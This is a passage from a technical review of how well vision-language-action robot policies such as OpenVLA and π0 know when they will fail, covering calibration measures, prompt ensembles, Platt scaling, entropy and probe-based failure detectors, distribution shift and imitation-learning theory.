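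Their explanation is that a policy can be unsure about a choice that doesn't affect success, such as whether to open or close an empty gripper on the way to an object. This resembles the earlier example of the bottle that operators pass on either side.

The near-chance result applies to the plain average of the token probabilities, but the full sequence may contain more information. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a small network to predict outcomes from whole sequences of OpenVLA's token probabilities, and it reached an AUROC of 0.73 on tasks outside its training data.

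### Confidence during a rollout

Before a robot moves, its policy has seen only one image, so Zollo and Zemel expected confidence to become more accurate as the policy gathered more information. They measured calibration at 100 stages of a rollout for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six combinations of model and suite, ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or deteriorated, in some cases almost to where they had started. UniVLA showed a similar pattern.

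The gap in average confidence between successful and failed rollouts was also widest around the middle and closed again near the end. Token probabilities describe only the next movement, which can be obvious even when the task can no longer succeed. If a bottle has rolled off the table, the chance of putting it on the rack is zero, but the policy may still assign a high probability to moving the arm toward the rack. An operator watching the confidence score would see it rise again just as the failure became irreversible.

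Averaging all the confidences since the start of the rollout improved the Brier score throughout, because failed rollouts ended up with relatively lower scores. But it generally made ECE worse, because it squeezed the scores together. Near the end of the task, almost every rollout in the lowest-confidence bin failed, even though confidence there was still high. The averaged score could be useful for ranking rollouts, but not as a probability.

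"Halfway through" is hard to turn into a rule for a working robot because Zollo and Zemel calculated each stage from the rollout's final length, which nobody knows in advance. Also, a successful rollout in LIBERO ends when the task is complete, while a failed one continues until the time limit. If, hypothetically, successes took 100 steps and failures took 220, the halfway comparison would set step 50 of a success against step 110 of a failure. Some of the improvement may therefore come from failures having had more time to go wrong.

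Zollo and Zemel sketch how a monitor might use changes in confidence over the course of a task. For the task "put the wine bottle on the rack", their rule stops the arm if confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and the gripper is within a few inches of an object or already touching one. In one rollout, confidence dropped sharply before the gripper reached the bottle. The gripper later knocked the bottle over, so the rule might have prevented the accident. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during the grasp, but the robot still succeeded. They present these cases as illustrations and did not build the proximity detector that the rule requires.

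### Averaging over rephrased instructions

The first of Zollo and Zemel's two remedies is the prompt ensemble. A language model writes 20 rephrasings of the instruction, for example "Lift the black bowl" for "Pick up the black bowl". The policy processes the same image with each rephrasing, and the average of the 20 confidences becomes the new score. The robot still acts only on the original instruction. The idea is that wording affects confidence in ways unrelated to the task, and that averaging cancels some of this noise.

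The ensemble reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite, from 0.060 to 0.036 on the Object suite, and from 0.151 to 0.116 on the Goal suite. Two other sets of rephrasings, written to different specifications, also reduced it on all three suites. The other policies gained much less. On the Spatial suite, NORA's ECE fell from 0.099 to 0.092 and UniVLA's from 0.162 to 0.157, while MolmoAct's rose very slightly.

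The Brier score improved far less than ECE, from 0.150 to 0.145 for OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. Predicting the average success rate for every rollout would have scored 0.142, which is slightly better. The ensemble therefore made the overall level of confidence more accurate but added little information about which rollouts would succeed.

Noise reduction may not fully explain the improvement in ECE. Rephrasing an instruction often changes what the policy would do. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA's first movement matched the original in all six motion coordinates for only 13% of the rephrasings, though most of the differences were small. Li, Tan and colleagues found that a paraphrase greatly reduces OpenVLA's success on this suite. If unfamiliar wording also lowers OpenVLA's confidence across the board, averaging over rephrasings would lower a score that was too high, and ECE would improve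 even if no noise cancelled out. This would also fit the small effect on UniVLA, whose scores were already too low.

*VLAConf* independently tested both scores on OpenVLA-OFT, the revised OpenVLA. Before the first movement, the plain token probability had an average ECE of 0.212. A prompt ensemble followed by a correction fitted to known outcomes reduced this to 0.036. However, the corrected scores clustered around the average success rate and hardly separated successes from failures. On the Spatial suite, their Brier score was 0.1820, barely better than the 0.1824 from always predicting the success rate. The ensemble also took 713 milliseconds per query, compared with 65 for the plain score, though Zollo and Zemel note that running the rephrased prompts in parallel can avoid most of the delay.

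### Rescaling each movement coordinate

The correction in that test was Platt scaling, a standard method that Zollo and Zemel also used as the starting point for their second remedy. It takes a set of rollouts with known outcomes and fits a curve that converts the raw confidence $c$ into a probability of success:

$$g(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}}.$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values that give the lowest NLL on these rollouts. Changing $\beta$ shifts all the scores up or down, and changing $\alpha$ spreads them out or pulls them together. Neither affects the robot's movements. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the order of the rollouts also stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

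A single calibration curve treats all seven movement coordinates alike. But nearly every demonstration contains a command to open or close the gripper, while large wrist rotations may be rare, so the seven probabilities may not be equally reliable. Zollo and Zemel compared each coordinate's probability with the success of the whole rollout and found that ECE differed by a factor of up to two between coordinates, though no coordinate was consistently the best or worst calibrated.

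Action-wise Platt scaling therefore fits a separate curve for each coordinate and averages the results:

$$\tilde c=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d p_d+\beta_d)}},$$

where $p_d$ is the probability of the selected token for coordinate $d$. If the gripper's probability says little about success, its $\alpha_d$ can be close to zero, and the gripper then adds nearly the same amount to every score. The new score can therefore rank rollouts differently from the old one, which ordinary Platt scaling with a positive $\alpha$ can't do.

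Zollo and Zemel tested this with MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA on the Spatial and Goal suites. They fitted the curves to a random fifth of the rollouts, measured ECE on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than a single one, by almost 20% in some cases, even though a fifth of a suite is only 100 rollouts. For OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, these would include about 17 failures, from which the method has to fit 14 numbers.

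The test rollouts came from the same ten tasks as the fitting rollouts, so the results don't show whether the curves would still apply in a new kitchen.

### Uncertainty and human ratings of the movement

Signals other than token probabilities, such as jerky movement, might also indicate trouble. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared eight measures of uncertainty with human judgement in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. Four use token probabilities, three measure how abruptly the commands change from step to step, and one measures how much the commands differ when the policy processes the same input several times. The team ran OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA on four tasks in SimplerEnv, a different simulator from LIBERO. Engineers then watched the 908 successful rollouts and rated each high, medium or low quality.

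These ratings measure how well the robot performed the tasks it completed, not calibration, but they show that success rates can leave out large differences in quality. π0 picked up the object in 161 of 500 scenes and SpatialVLA in 191, but the engineers gave the top rating to only 51 of π0's successes, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's. Low-rated successes included repeated drops and collisions.

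The token-based measures were unreliable across tasks, even for the same policy. For π0, low token probability went with poor ratings when the robot picked up an object (a rank correlation of 0.60) and with good ratings when it placed one object on top of another (–0.66). Valle and colleagues also compared failed rollouts with the highest-rated successes. Their results for π0 convert to an AUROC of 0.92 for picking up and 0.20 for placing on top. An operator who had checked the measure only on picking up would have trusted it on placing on top, where low token probability was a sign of success rather than failure.

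Measures of abrupt movement did better, with moderate to strong correlations in 8 of the 12 combinations of policy and task. This count is tentative, because some combinations had fewer than ten successes and OpenVLA's success rate was never above 14%. In some failed rollouts the robot did not move at all, perhaps because the policy had not located the object. These measures miss such failures because a motionless arm gets a perfect score for smoothness. A minimum-movement threshold would catch them, as Valle and colleagues point out, but the measures would still miss an arm that smoothly picks up the wrong object.

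### Why physical calibration studies are rare

The cost of a physical study depends on how precise its results have to be. If a robot's true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the rate measured over $n$ independent rollouts is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is $\sqrt{0.09/50}=0.042$ with 50 rollouts and $\sqrt{0.09/500}=0.013$ with 500. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or roughly 8 percentage points for 50 rollouts and 3 points for 500.

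Many physical experiments are smaller than that. An example in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two policies on a pancake task, where one succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and the other in 11 of 17. Despite the gap of almost 19 percentage points, there was still an 11% probability that the second policy was better. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 rollouts for conclusions about a single task. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives about the same number for reporting one success rate on a physical robot. It also cites a team at the Toyota Research Institute that uses 50 physical or 200 simulated rollouts per task and warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

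Estimating ECE takes even more rollouts, because it requires a success rate for every bin. With 50 rollouts in 12 bins, each bin contains about four. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.13 by chance, which is higher than most of the values in the table of LIBERO results. Reducing the standard error in each bin to 0.03 would take 100 rollouts per bin, or 1,200 for one policy in one set of conditions. Assuming each rollout takes two minutes, including the time to put the objects back, that is 40 hours of supervised robot time. The 11,000 rollouts in Zollo and Zemel's study would take more than 360 hours.

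*VLAConf* includes one of the few calibration tests on a physical robot. It uses 151 rollouts of three tasks to evaluate a confidence score based on a policy's internal activity. The robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts at placing a cup, 43 of 53 at putting a toy duck into a cooker, and 24 of 48 at folding a towel. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 for the cup, 0.05 for the duck and 0.16 for the towel. With about 50 rollouts per task, these differences in ECE could easily be due to chance.

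Existing recordings from physical robots are not always a substitute. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used recordings of a Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. This set works well for measuring AUROC, which does not depend on how common failures are. But it can't show whether a stated 90% chance of success is correct for that robot in ordinary use, because whoever assembled the set fixed the success rate at 50%.

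## Shift experiments: whether the policy's outputs register unfamiliar conditions

A poorly calibrated signal can still warn an operator if it changes when the robot is about to fail. Researchers have looked for such changes in token probabilities, disagreement between several sampled actions, and the robot's commands over time. Simple averages of these signals often distinguish failures from successes no better than chance, but trained detectors can extract useful information from the same outputs, even in altered scenes. There is very little direct evidence on the separate question of whether a policy's own confidence is miscalibrated under distribution shift.

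### A black rectangle over the camera image

In June 2026, Mahato and Ren compared OpenVLA's outputs with its internal activity when a black rectangle covered part of every camera image. The instruction and starting positions stayed the same. They used five of the long LIBERO-10 tasks, with 20 rollouts per task in each condition. The occlusion reduced success from 57 to 17 of 100 rollouts.

The software logged a failure when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If none of these happened, it logged the failure at the time limit. The test was whether a warning score was higher in the 15 steps before the logged failure than at other times in the same failed rollouts.

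One score, action disagreement, came from the policy's outputs. Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image slightly in several random ways, ran the policy on each copy, and measured how much the resulting actions varied. This score had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. The other score came from a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the values in one layer of the network. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972.

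The rectangle was present from the first step, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network registers a coming failure internally but not in its outputs. If disagreement had jumped immediately and stayed high, comparing steps within the same rollout would still have given an AUROC of about 0.5. Mahato and Ren do not report whether disagreement was higher with the rectangle than without it, and they did not record token probabilities. They also trained the probe on labelled failures, whereas the disagreement score involved no training, so the gap between the two may partly reflect that difference.

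The probe's score is probably too high as well. The rollouts used to fit and test it shared tasks, starting states and a random seed, so some test rollouts may have nearly repeated ones used for fitting. Mahato and Ren therefore call the result retrospective separability rather than prediction. In another run, the robot paused briefly after each warning, which changed the rest of the rollout. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815, and the AUROC of a probe on another layer fell from 0.801 to 0.557. A drop would be expected if the probe had relied on near-repeats, though pausing may have affected the scores in other ways.

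The probe did less well on a disturbance it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the whole camera image instead of covering part of it. A third disturbance, which altered the colours, produced no failures in 100 rollouts, so it could not test the probe. The lack of failures is strange, because the policy failed 43 times with unaltered images.

The probe also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout when the image was unaltered. This is partly because Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in these same rollouts. Their figures imply about 380 steps per rollout, so about 19 would exceed the threshold however good the probe was. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, since the policy often fails even with unaltered images. In the occluded rollouts, only about 35% of the steps the probe flagged fell within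 the 15-step window, averaged over possible thresholds.

### Short peaks in entropy

A common way to summarise token probabilities is entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the available bins. For one movement coordinate with bin probabilities $p(v)$,

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

Entropy is zero when one bin has all the probability and about 5.5 when all 256 bins are equally likely. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy predicts OpenVLA's failures on the four standard LIBERO suites. On LIBERO-10, average entropy over a rollout predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.468.

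They argue that averaging over a whole rollout hides the useful part of the signal. As an invented example, suppose entropy is 1 throughout a 400-step rollout, except for 20 steps around a failed grasp, when it rises to 3. The average for the rollout is 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The average over a 70-step window containing those 20 steps is 1.57.

Tang and colleagues therefore slid a window along the rollout and used the highest windowed average as the score. The highest single-step value did worse than the average over the whole rollout, because successful rollouts also contain brief, harmless peaks. Windows of 50 to 90 steps worked best.

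They also tuned the score on half of the rollouts and tested it on the other half, adjusting the window length, the weight of each movement coordinate, and the weight of moments when a command reverses direction. The tuned score weighted reversals far more than steady movement on the Spatial and LIBERO-10 suites, but far less on the Object and Goal suites. The table shows the AUROC for each score.

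| Suite | Average entropy | Highest 70-step average | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 |

The tuning does not always carry over to other tasks. With settings tuned on the Spatial suite, the AUROC on LIBERO-10 was 0.715, barely better than the untuned window's 0.699.

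Rollout length may explain some of the improvement. Failed rollouts run longer, so they contain more windows, and the maximum across more windows tends to be higher by chance. Tang and colleagues describe no correction for this. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues equalised the lengths, and their trained network still reached 0.73 from OpenVLA's token probabilities, so length can't be the whole explanation.

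All of these rollouts took place in familiar scenes. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) gives a small example of token confidence responding to a change, although its policy is not a VLA. The paper plots the policy's confidence while the environment changes partway through a task, and confidence drops around the moment things start to move. It calls these scores well calibrated because the policy, when made to choose again, changed 61% of its low-confidence tokens but only 15% of its high-confidence ones. These percentages measure how stable the policy's choices are rather than how often the robot succeeds.

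### Freezing, drifting and phantom grasps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tri-Info* that entropy can either rise or fall when a robot fails, so high uncertainty is not always the sign to look for. Their entropy measure captures how varied the robot's recent actions are, rather than how the policy spreads probability over possible next actions.

When the arm freezes, its actions become nearly identical and entropy drops sharply. Entropy rises sharply when the arm drifts away from the goal and moves erratically. An alarm triggered only by high entropy would therefore miss a frozen arm.

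A phantom grasp is harder to detect because the robot keeps moving as if it were holding an object. Yang and colleagues look for it with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. During a phantom grasp, the robot's actions have less to do with the changes it observes, so the mutual information between the two falls. The mutual information between consecutive actions,

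$$I(A_t;A_{t+1})=H(A_{t+1})-H(A_{t+1}\mid A_t),$$

fell in all three kinds of failure, meaning that each action said less about the next.

These patterns come from 20 labelled failures of each kind. Yang and colleagues aligned the failures at the moment their detector raised an alarm. Because the detector uses the same three signals, this alignment ensures that the signals show some change at that moment.

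The detector feeds each signal to a small recurrent network and averages the three results. Yang and colleagues measure its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. On familiar LIBERO tasks, the standard version, which uses the policy's internal activity, and a version limited to the executed actions and the arm's joint positions both scored 0.88. When applied to other policies and robots without retraining on labelled failures, the standard version averaged 0.87 and the limited version 0.79. The robot's visible behavior can therefore reveal many failures, but internal activity helps when the detector is applied to new policies and robots.

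### Agreement between successive plans

Policies such as π0 plan a chunk of movements, execute some of them, and then plan again. If, for example, a policy plans 16 movements and executes eight, the old and new plans both cover the next eight. Large differences between the plans for those eight movements suggest that the policy keeps switching between different courses of action.

A monitor called STAC uses this idea. At each planning step, it samples many possible chunks and measures how far their distribution has moved from that of the previous step's samples over the period both cover. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets the threshold using 50 successful rollouts for each simulated setting, after removing those in which the robot moved unacceptably, for instance with jitter.

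*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that sampling from one fixed policy mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. In an unfamiliar scene, the samples may all contain the same mistake. Checking for consistency between plans can miss failures for a similar reason. A π0.5 arm asked for the plate could have perfectly consistent plans while smoothly carrying a bowl to the cabinet.

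STAC's results varied accordingly in Yang and colleagues' tests. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.61 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.33 when they took the threshold from a simulated π0.5 and applied it to a different policy on a physical arm. Adding a recurrent network to the same signal raised these figures to 0.81 and 0.76, so the consistency signal contains information that a simple threshold misses.

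Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, avoid repeated sampling. They compare the single plan the policy has just produced with its previous one. If $H$ is the number of movements in a plan, $s$ the number the robot executes before planning again, and $D$ the number of coordinates, the disagreement is

$$\text{TCE}_t=\frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\left\|a_{t+i\mid t-s}-a_{t+i\mid t}\right\|^2,$$

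where $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the movement for time $t+i$ in the plan made at time $t$. TCE stands for temporal consistency error. OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so for this policy the measure becomes the squared difference between consecutive movements. ActProbe also uses the overall size of the planned movements, because oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small recurrent network turns both signals into a probability of failure.

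Huang and colleagues tested how well ActProbe ranks rollouts a quarter of the way through. On tasks absent from its training data, ActProbe's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.76 across four combinations of policy and simulator. SAFE-MLP, a detector trained on internal activity, scored 0.59 to 0.71 on the same tasks. On familiar tasks, SAFE-MLP was sometimes better, as with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 (0.81 compared with 0.76).

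Some of ActProbe's performance comes from inputs other than the movements. The network also receives the elapsed time and an encoding of the instruction, which may indicate how difficult the task is. For pick-and-place tasks, removing the instruction reduced AUROC from 0.725 to 0.612.

The physical test was less encouraging. Huang and colleagues took a version of ActProbe trained on a simulated arm and applied it to a humanoid robot attempting two unfamiliar tasks. It correctly classified 11 of 24 rollouts, compared with 5 for SAFE-MLP and 1 for a simplified version of STAC. But at least one of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right in 12 or more.

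### OpenVLA under seven kinds of shift

These detectors mostly faced tasks or robots that were new to them, but the policy was often in familiar conditions. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) changed the policy's conditions by running OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks with the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus, for 1,400 rollouts in total. The policy failed in 649 rollouts, and failure rates ranged from 27.5% with a new object layout to 77.5% with a new camera viewpoint.

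Each detector was trained on nine tasks and tested on the tenth. After 60 movements, before any successful rollout had finished, the detectors had the following AUROCs.

| Information available to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Kind of shift only | 0.674 |
| Movement commands only | 0.776 |
| Internal activity (SAFE-MLP) | 0.806 |
| Movement commands, time and instruction (ActProbe) | 0.813 |
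| Commands, internal activity and kind of shift (VLA-Scope) | 0.850 |

The policy's outputs contained information about failure in these altered scenes. ActProbe did about as well as SAFE-MLP, whereas their scores in the occlusion experiment were far apart, at 0.496 and 0.972.

Some of this ranking could come from separating camera changes from less dangerous layout changes, much as the robot in the earlier worked example could distinguish only between its two kitchens. But commands also differed between successes and failures within the same kind of shift. Zhu and colleagues compared them separately for each of the 70 combinations of task and shift, and in 58 the typical failed rollout had larger jumps between consecutive movements than the typical success.

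VLA-Scope's warnings became more reliable as the rollout went on. Its AUROC was 0.685 after 10 movements, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. In one failure that it missed after 60 movements, the arm was making small, unremarkable movements at the time, then barely moved for more than 100 steps and ran out of time.

Even an AUROC of 0.850 can mean many false alarms if one momentary warning is enough to stop the robot. By the 60th movement, VLA-Scope's risk estimate had exceeded 50% at least once in 84% of failures, but also in 51% of successes. When only the estimate at the 60th movement counted, VLA-Scope flagged 71% of failures and 12.5% of successes.

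Zhu and colleagues included all seven kinds of shift in the training data, so their detectors had already seen failures with moved cameras and reworded instructions. The results don't show how well a detector trained only in the familiar kitchen would work after somebody moves the camera.

### Calibration without refitting

AUROC can't show whether confidence is miscalibrated under shift. A direct test would fit any correction to a policy's confidence score in familiar conditions, then measure ECE in altered conditions without further adjustment. No published study appears to have done this for a VLA's native confidence.

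The closest studies each leave out part of the test. Zollo and Zemel measure ECE, but only on standard LIBERO tasks. *VLAConf* reports ECE on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, but only after refitting the correction to outcomes from each altered suite. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests reworded instructions, but its "calibration" measure is the rank correlation between uncertainty and success. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it could be perfect even if every confidence were far too high.

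Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained predictors on some tasks and measured their Brier scores on others without refitting. Their best predictor based on OpenVLA's token probabilities did only slightly worse on new LIBERO tasks (0.197) than on familiar ones (0.191). On a physical WidowX arm, the score worsened from 0.156 to 0.192. However, the Brier score combines calibration with ranking, and tasks that are new to the predictor may not be new to the policy.

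*RoboJev* (2026) directly measures calibration for a different kind of model, a vision-language model that watches a robot's attempt and estimates whether it succeeded. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.032 on one robot arm, the SO-101, and 0.148 in unfamiliar settings. It often erred by underestimating success, so unfamiliar conditions do not necessarily make a score overconfident.

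An alarm threshold can stop working under new conditions even when the scores still rank failures above successes, because all the scores may rise or fall together. Yang and colleagues observed this when they moved a version of the SAFE detector from simulated tasks to a physical arm placing a block in a cup. Its AUROC was 0.86, but its balanced accuracy with the old threshold was only 0.53.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set detector thresholds on familiar tasks to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, then tested them on new tasks. A false alarm stops a robot that would have succeeded. Existing detectors stayed within the false-alarm limit on the new tasks in at most 21% of the runs where the method had found an acceptable threshold. Their own detector, calibrated for both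 false alarms and early detection, did so in 40% to 86% of such runs, depending on the setting.

Thresholds can also fail when the scene or wording changes. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trained and calibrated a failure detector for π0 on a physical robot's rollouts in familiar conditions, then tested it with clutter, new objects and other changes. The detector's F1 score, which is high only if it catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct, averaged 0.41 across nine alarm settings. Calling every rollout a failure would have scored 0.73. Adding rollouts with such changes to the calibration data raised the detector's average only to 0.45.

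These threshold failures occurred in detectors that researchers added to the policy. The evidence that native confidence is miscalibrated under shift is indirect, but it is fairly strong for OpenVLA. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and the success rate. With the black rectangle in view, OpenVLA succeeded in 17% of rollouts, so a calibrated score would average about 0.17. Its average confidence on familiar LIBERO-10 tasks was probably around 0.91. Even if the rectangle had reduced this to 0.5, the ECE would be at least 0.33.

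The gap could be much smaller for newer policies that succeed in over 90% of LIBERO-Plus rollouts, since their average confidence can exceed their success rate by at most ten percentage points. For OpenVLA, recording token probabilities during an ordinary LIBERO-Plus evaluation would let researchers measure the gap instead of inferring it.

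## Theory and a training experiment: why imitation does not teach a policy when it will fail

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict what a human demonstrator would do next, not whether the task will succeed. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) argues that this is why a robot can keep acting confidently after a missed grasp. The argument is a good explanation of why a policy's probabilities may not indicate that it is about to fail, but it explains less about why the policy fails, which seems to depend more on the choice of training data.

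### What the loss measures

OpenVLA learns with the logarithmic loss. If $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after observation $o$, training looks for the policy that minimises

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{(o,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid o).$$

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that this is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable.

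To see what the ideal result would be, take one observation $o$ that occurs many times in the data, and let $p(a\mid o)$ be the share of demonstrators who chose action $a$ there. The average loss at $o$ is

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid o)\log\pi(a\mid o)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first term is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which the policy can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrators' frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. If 70 of 100 demonstrators moved left in the same situation, the best probability for "left" is therefore 0.70.

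NLL, one of the calibration measures introduced earlier, applies the same logarithmic score to predictions of success and failure. Behaviour cloning therefore does push a policy toward calibrated probabilities, but they are probabilities of what the demonstrator will do next. Foster and colleagues assume nothing about how good the demonstrator is, and a policy trained on someone who drops every second bowl would minimise the loss by dropping bowls at the same rate.

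If an observation $o'$ never occurs in the data, the sum contains no term for it, so two policies that agree on the demonstrations have the same loss even if they differ completely at $o'$. A neural network uses the same weights for every observation, so training still affects its output at $o'$, but only through the similarities it has learned between $o'$ and the demonstrations. Its probabilities at $o'$ may be spread across many movements or concentrated on one. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect confidence to fall when it should, though it doesn't predict overconfidence either.

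### Demonstrations without failures

Adding a success-prediction term to the loss would not help much with the usual data. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) notes that robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations and contain little about recovering from mistakes. If all 50 demonstrations of a task succeed, a success predictor can achieve a perfect score on them by always predicting a 100% chance of success.

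Training on more successes doesn't supply the missing contrast either. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) describes an experiment in which a trained policy produced 50 rollouts per task for further training. Training on only the successful rollouts raised the success rate on LIBERO-10 from 79.4% to 81.4%. The rate reached 87.8% when a software agent also repaired the failed rollouts and added them as corrective demonstrations. The repairs started from states where the policy had run into trouble, and its successful rollouts rarely contained such states.

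Successful demonstrations can still teach some recovery. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, describe the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 long household tasks in simulation. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, all successful. After training on the 50 tasks together, the policy could pick up fallen objects, which demonstrations of a single task did not show. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that varied tasks expose the policy to a wider range of states. For example, an object on the floor may be the result of a failure in one task and the normal starting point of another.

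### How small errors compound

A policy can reach unfamiliar states without anybody touching the scene, because its own mistakes take it there. The classic analysis is by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each worth one point if the robot does it properly, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in states like those in the demonstrations. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the result, the expected loss compared with the expert is at most on the order of

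$$\min(T,\ \epsilon T^2).$$

The square appears because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps to lose afterwards. For example, a policy that errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers loses about 19 steps of a 200-step task on average. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the loss to about 71 steps. If the policy could recover within five steps of each mistake, it would lose only about one step in the shorter task and two in the longer one.

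This bound describes the worst case, and later results have been both more and less favorable. Foster and colleagues proved that training with the logarithmic loss can avoid the squared growth when the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same network at every step, and that network can represent the expert. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

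*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a harsher result for continuous movements. The error of a smooth, deterministic learned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system naturally damps disturbances. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. In the paper's simulations, planning movements in chunks and sampling them from a diffusion model, which is closely related to flow matching, also avoided it. Neither OpenVLA, which uses discrete bins, nor π0, which samples chunks, neatly fits the assumptions of the exponential result.

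These theorems matter here because even a tiny error rate can lead a policy into states where the training loss did not constrain its probabilities. The theorems themselves do not address confidence.

### A missed grasp

In an invented version of the black-bowl failure described earlier, the gripper closes on the bowl, rises and moves toward the plate in all 50 demonstrations. Whenever the gripper is closed and 10 cm above the table, every demonstrator moves it toward the plate next. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy gives that movement a probability close to 1, and in this example it learns 0.98.

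In deployment, the gripper misses the bowl by a centimetre, closes on air and rises. The arm's joint angles are almost the same as in the demonstrations, but the bowl is still on the table, a combination that no demonstration contains. A policy that checks whether the gripper holds the bowl and one that relies only on the arm's position would fit the demonstrations equally well. The policy that relies only on position assigns a probability of 0.98 to moving toward the plate, even though that movement can't complete the task.

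Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, propose this explanation for policies that carry on after a failed grasp. They write the condition as

$$\pi(\text{transport}\mid v,x,\ell)>\pi(\text{retry}\mid v,x,\ell),$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the robot's reading of its own position and $\ell$ the instruction. They present it as one possible cause and did not measure the probabilities.

A small experiment in *VREgo* (2026) shows that a policy can rely on the robot's own readings to this extent. The policy had learned to move blocks by training on 40 recorded demonstrations, and it received the gripper's current state as an input. Reversing that input reversed the first predicted grasp command in 146 of 155 queries, while blanking the camera image changed nothing. All the queries came from one rollout. OpenVLA receives no such readings, so it could make the equivalent mistake only by relying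 on the image of a closed, raised gripper.

FoRe addresses the problem with a force sensor. If the measured force drops to nearly zero while the command to grip is still active, a controller switches to a separate retry policy. Peng and colleagues trained that policy by putting the simulated arm in a carrying pose with the object still on the table, the combination missing from the demonstrations. On simulated tasks with a suction gripper, the full method raised π0.5's success rate from 85.9% to 92.4%. But the method also splits the original policy into two, one for grasping and one for carrying, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the retry data.

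### CalVLA: training the probabilities on outcomes

If OpenVLA's probabilities give little warning of failure because training never linked them to success, training them on outcomes should help. Godwin tested this in November 2026. Unmodified OpenVLA attempted each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks from 50 starting arrangements and succeeded in 243 of the 500 rollouts. Godwin used 350 of the arrangements for training, 50 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test.

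The training data were 11,378 pairs of moments. Each pair contained one moment from a successful rollout and one from a failed rollout of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. If $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the average token probabilities at the successful and failed moments, the loss for the pair is

$$\big[\max(0,\ 0.2-c^+ + c^-)\big]^2.$$

When confidence is 0.9 at both moments, the loss is 0.04. It reaches zero once confidence at the successful moment is at least 0.2 higher than at the other. This loss concerns only the order of the scores, so it does not train them to match the success rate. Godwin also tried a penalty for departing from the original policy, but the final version did not use it.

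On the test arrangements, OpenVLA's lowest token probability predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.449 before the policy was changed and 0.733 after, averaged over readings 130 and 260 steps into the rollout. The score was computed the same way both times, so the improvement came from the change in the policy. This supports the argument that imitation alone had not trained the probabilities to track success.

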